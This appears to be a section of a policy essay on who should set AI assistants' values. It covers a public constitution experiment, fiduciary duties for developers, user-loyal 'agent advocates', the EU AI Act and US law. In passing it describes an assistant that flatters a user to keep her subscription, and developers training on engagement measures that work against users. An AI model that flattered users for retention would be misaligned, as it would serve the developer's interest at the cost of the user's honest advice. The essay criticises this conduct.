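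In 2023 Anthropic voluntarily asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI assistant. The resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own by roughly half, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. Ordinary people can evidently help write such rules. But the company chose the method and decided what to do with the result, so the participants advised it without holding it to account.

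### Advisers and agents with a duty to the user

Several proposals to strengthen the user's position fall between leaving everything to the market and putting values to a vote. The most modest make competition work better through portability and open access to models. They make switching easier for everyone, as Taylor recommends, and don't require officials to judge an assistant's opinions. But they don't change what users reward, so everybody in the town with the care home would still choose flattery.

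Fiduciary duties address a weakness in relying on users to leave. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers take on this role when they design assistants that present themselves as acting for the user and invite her to rely on them. A general assistant that someone has used for months, and that knows her circumstances, would be one example. Leaving doesn't protect her well enough, because she can't see how the developer trains and monitors the assistant, or what it will change next.

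Lange derives four duties:

- Loyalty bars the developer from serving itself at her expense, for instance by training on measures of engagement or retention that conflict with her interests. It must remove the conflict, neutralise it or stop.
- Care includes watching for harm that shows up only across many users.
- Good faith governs how the developer uses its power to revise the assistant.
- Candour includes telling her about changes that matter.

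A developer could breach these duties without harming anyone, just as a trustee can breach theirs by secretly betting a client's savings, even if the bet wins. The duty of loyalty would also forbid some behavior that competition rewards. For example, an assistant that flatters the woman to keep her subscription puts the developer's interest before hers.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to an earlier proposal of this kind for online platforms, because a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose profits may depend on practices that harm users. A statute could put users first, but it would have to substantially change how these companies make money. Fiduciary duties also protect only the individual user. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, and doesn't settle how the duties would apply to open-weight models that people run themselves. Loyalty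 also wouldn't determine how an assistant should rank the woman's career and her father, because two devoted advisers could disagree about that.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect large technology companies to control the first successful agents, which are assistants that act as well as talk, and to use them as go-betweens that also serve the company. Someone who had relied on such an agent for years would find it very hard to leave. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar instead propose agent advocates, which would work only for the user, as a lawyer works for a client, and might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting rivals out.

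An advocate could also make exit work better. It could put the woman's question to five assistants, report what each had left out, and move her records when she chose to switch. Few people would do that themselves. But the advocate would also run on a model, and whoever trained that model would have given it values. Even a perfectly loyal advocate might find her the most flattering assistant available, if that was what she wanted. The sister she had quarrelled with and the town with the care home would still need someone to represent them, because the advocate would act only for her.

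### What the law requires now

European law regulates how an assistant may influence people more than which values it may hold. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Deliberate covert persuasion might meet that test, but an accidental habit of mentioning the pension before the father almost certainly wouldn't. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks.

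No US federal statute sets the values of publicly sold AI assistants, and the First Amendment would restrict any such statute. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that government may not alter private speech to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. Courts have not settled how far this protects an assistant's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

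Consumer law offers some protection against broken promises. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after saying it wouldn't, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as deceptive. It would have much less basis for acting if a developer had promised nothing about how its assistant ranks duty and career. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on such matters, but neither the AI Act nor any federal statute requires them to consult the public or give users a reason before changing those rules.
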